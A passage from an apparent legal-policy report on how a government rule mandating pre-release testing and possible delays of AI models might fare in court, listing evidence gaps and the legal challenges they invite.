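| A comparison with audits and two or three other plausible measures | The agency ignored an obvious alternative |
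| Answers to the main public comments, including those on foreign models | The agency ignored an important part of the problem |
| A new comment period for any important evidence that arrived late | Developers had no chance to reply |
| Clear grounds for delaying a release, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court | The delay is an unlawful restraint on speech |

The trial tests would be the most useful new evidence, because the one-fifth figure is otherwise only an assumption. Testing even 30 models after their developers had finished checking them would give a judge something to defer to. *Prometheus* suggests that the agency should also publicly ask developers for their own data on delays and missed dangers. If they supply none, they will find it harder to complain that the agency's estimates are rough.

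If the agency relied on an existing statute, it would most likely lose for lack of authority, and its evidence about AI would not save the rule. If Congress had clearly authorised testing and delays, the most likely reason for losing would be how the agency accounted for delay. Judges tend to defer to experts about how dangerous a model might be, but they don't need technical knowledge to notice that an agency expects its tests to stop dangerous releases and has assigned almost no cost to stopping them.
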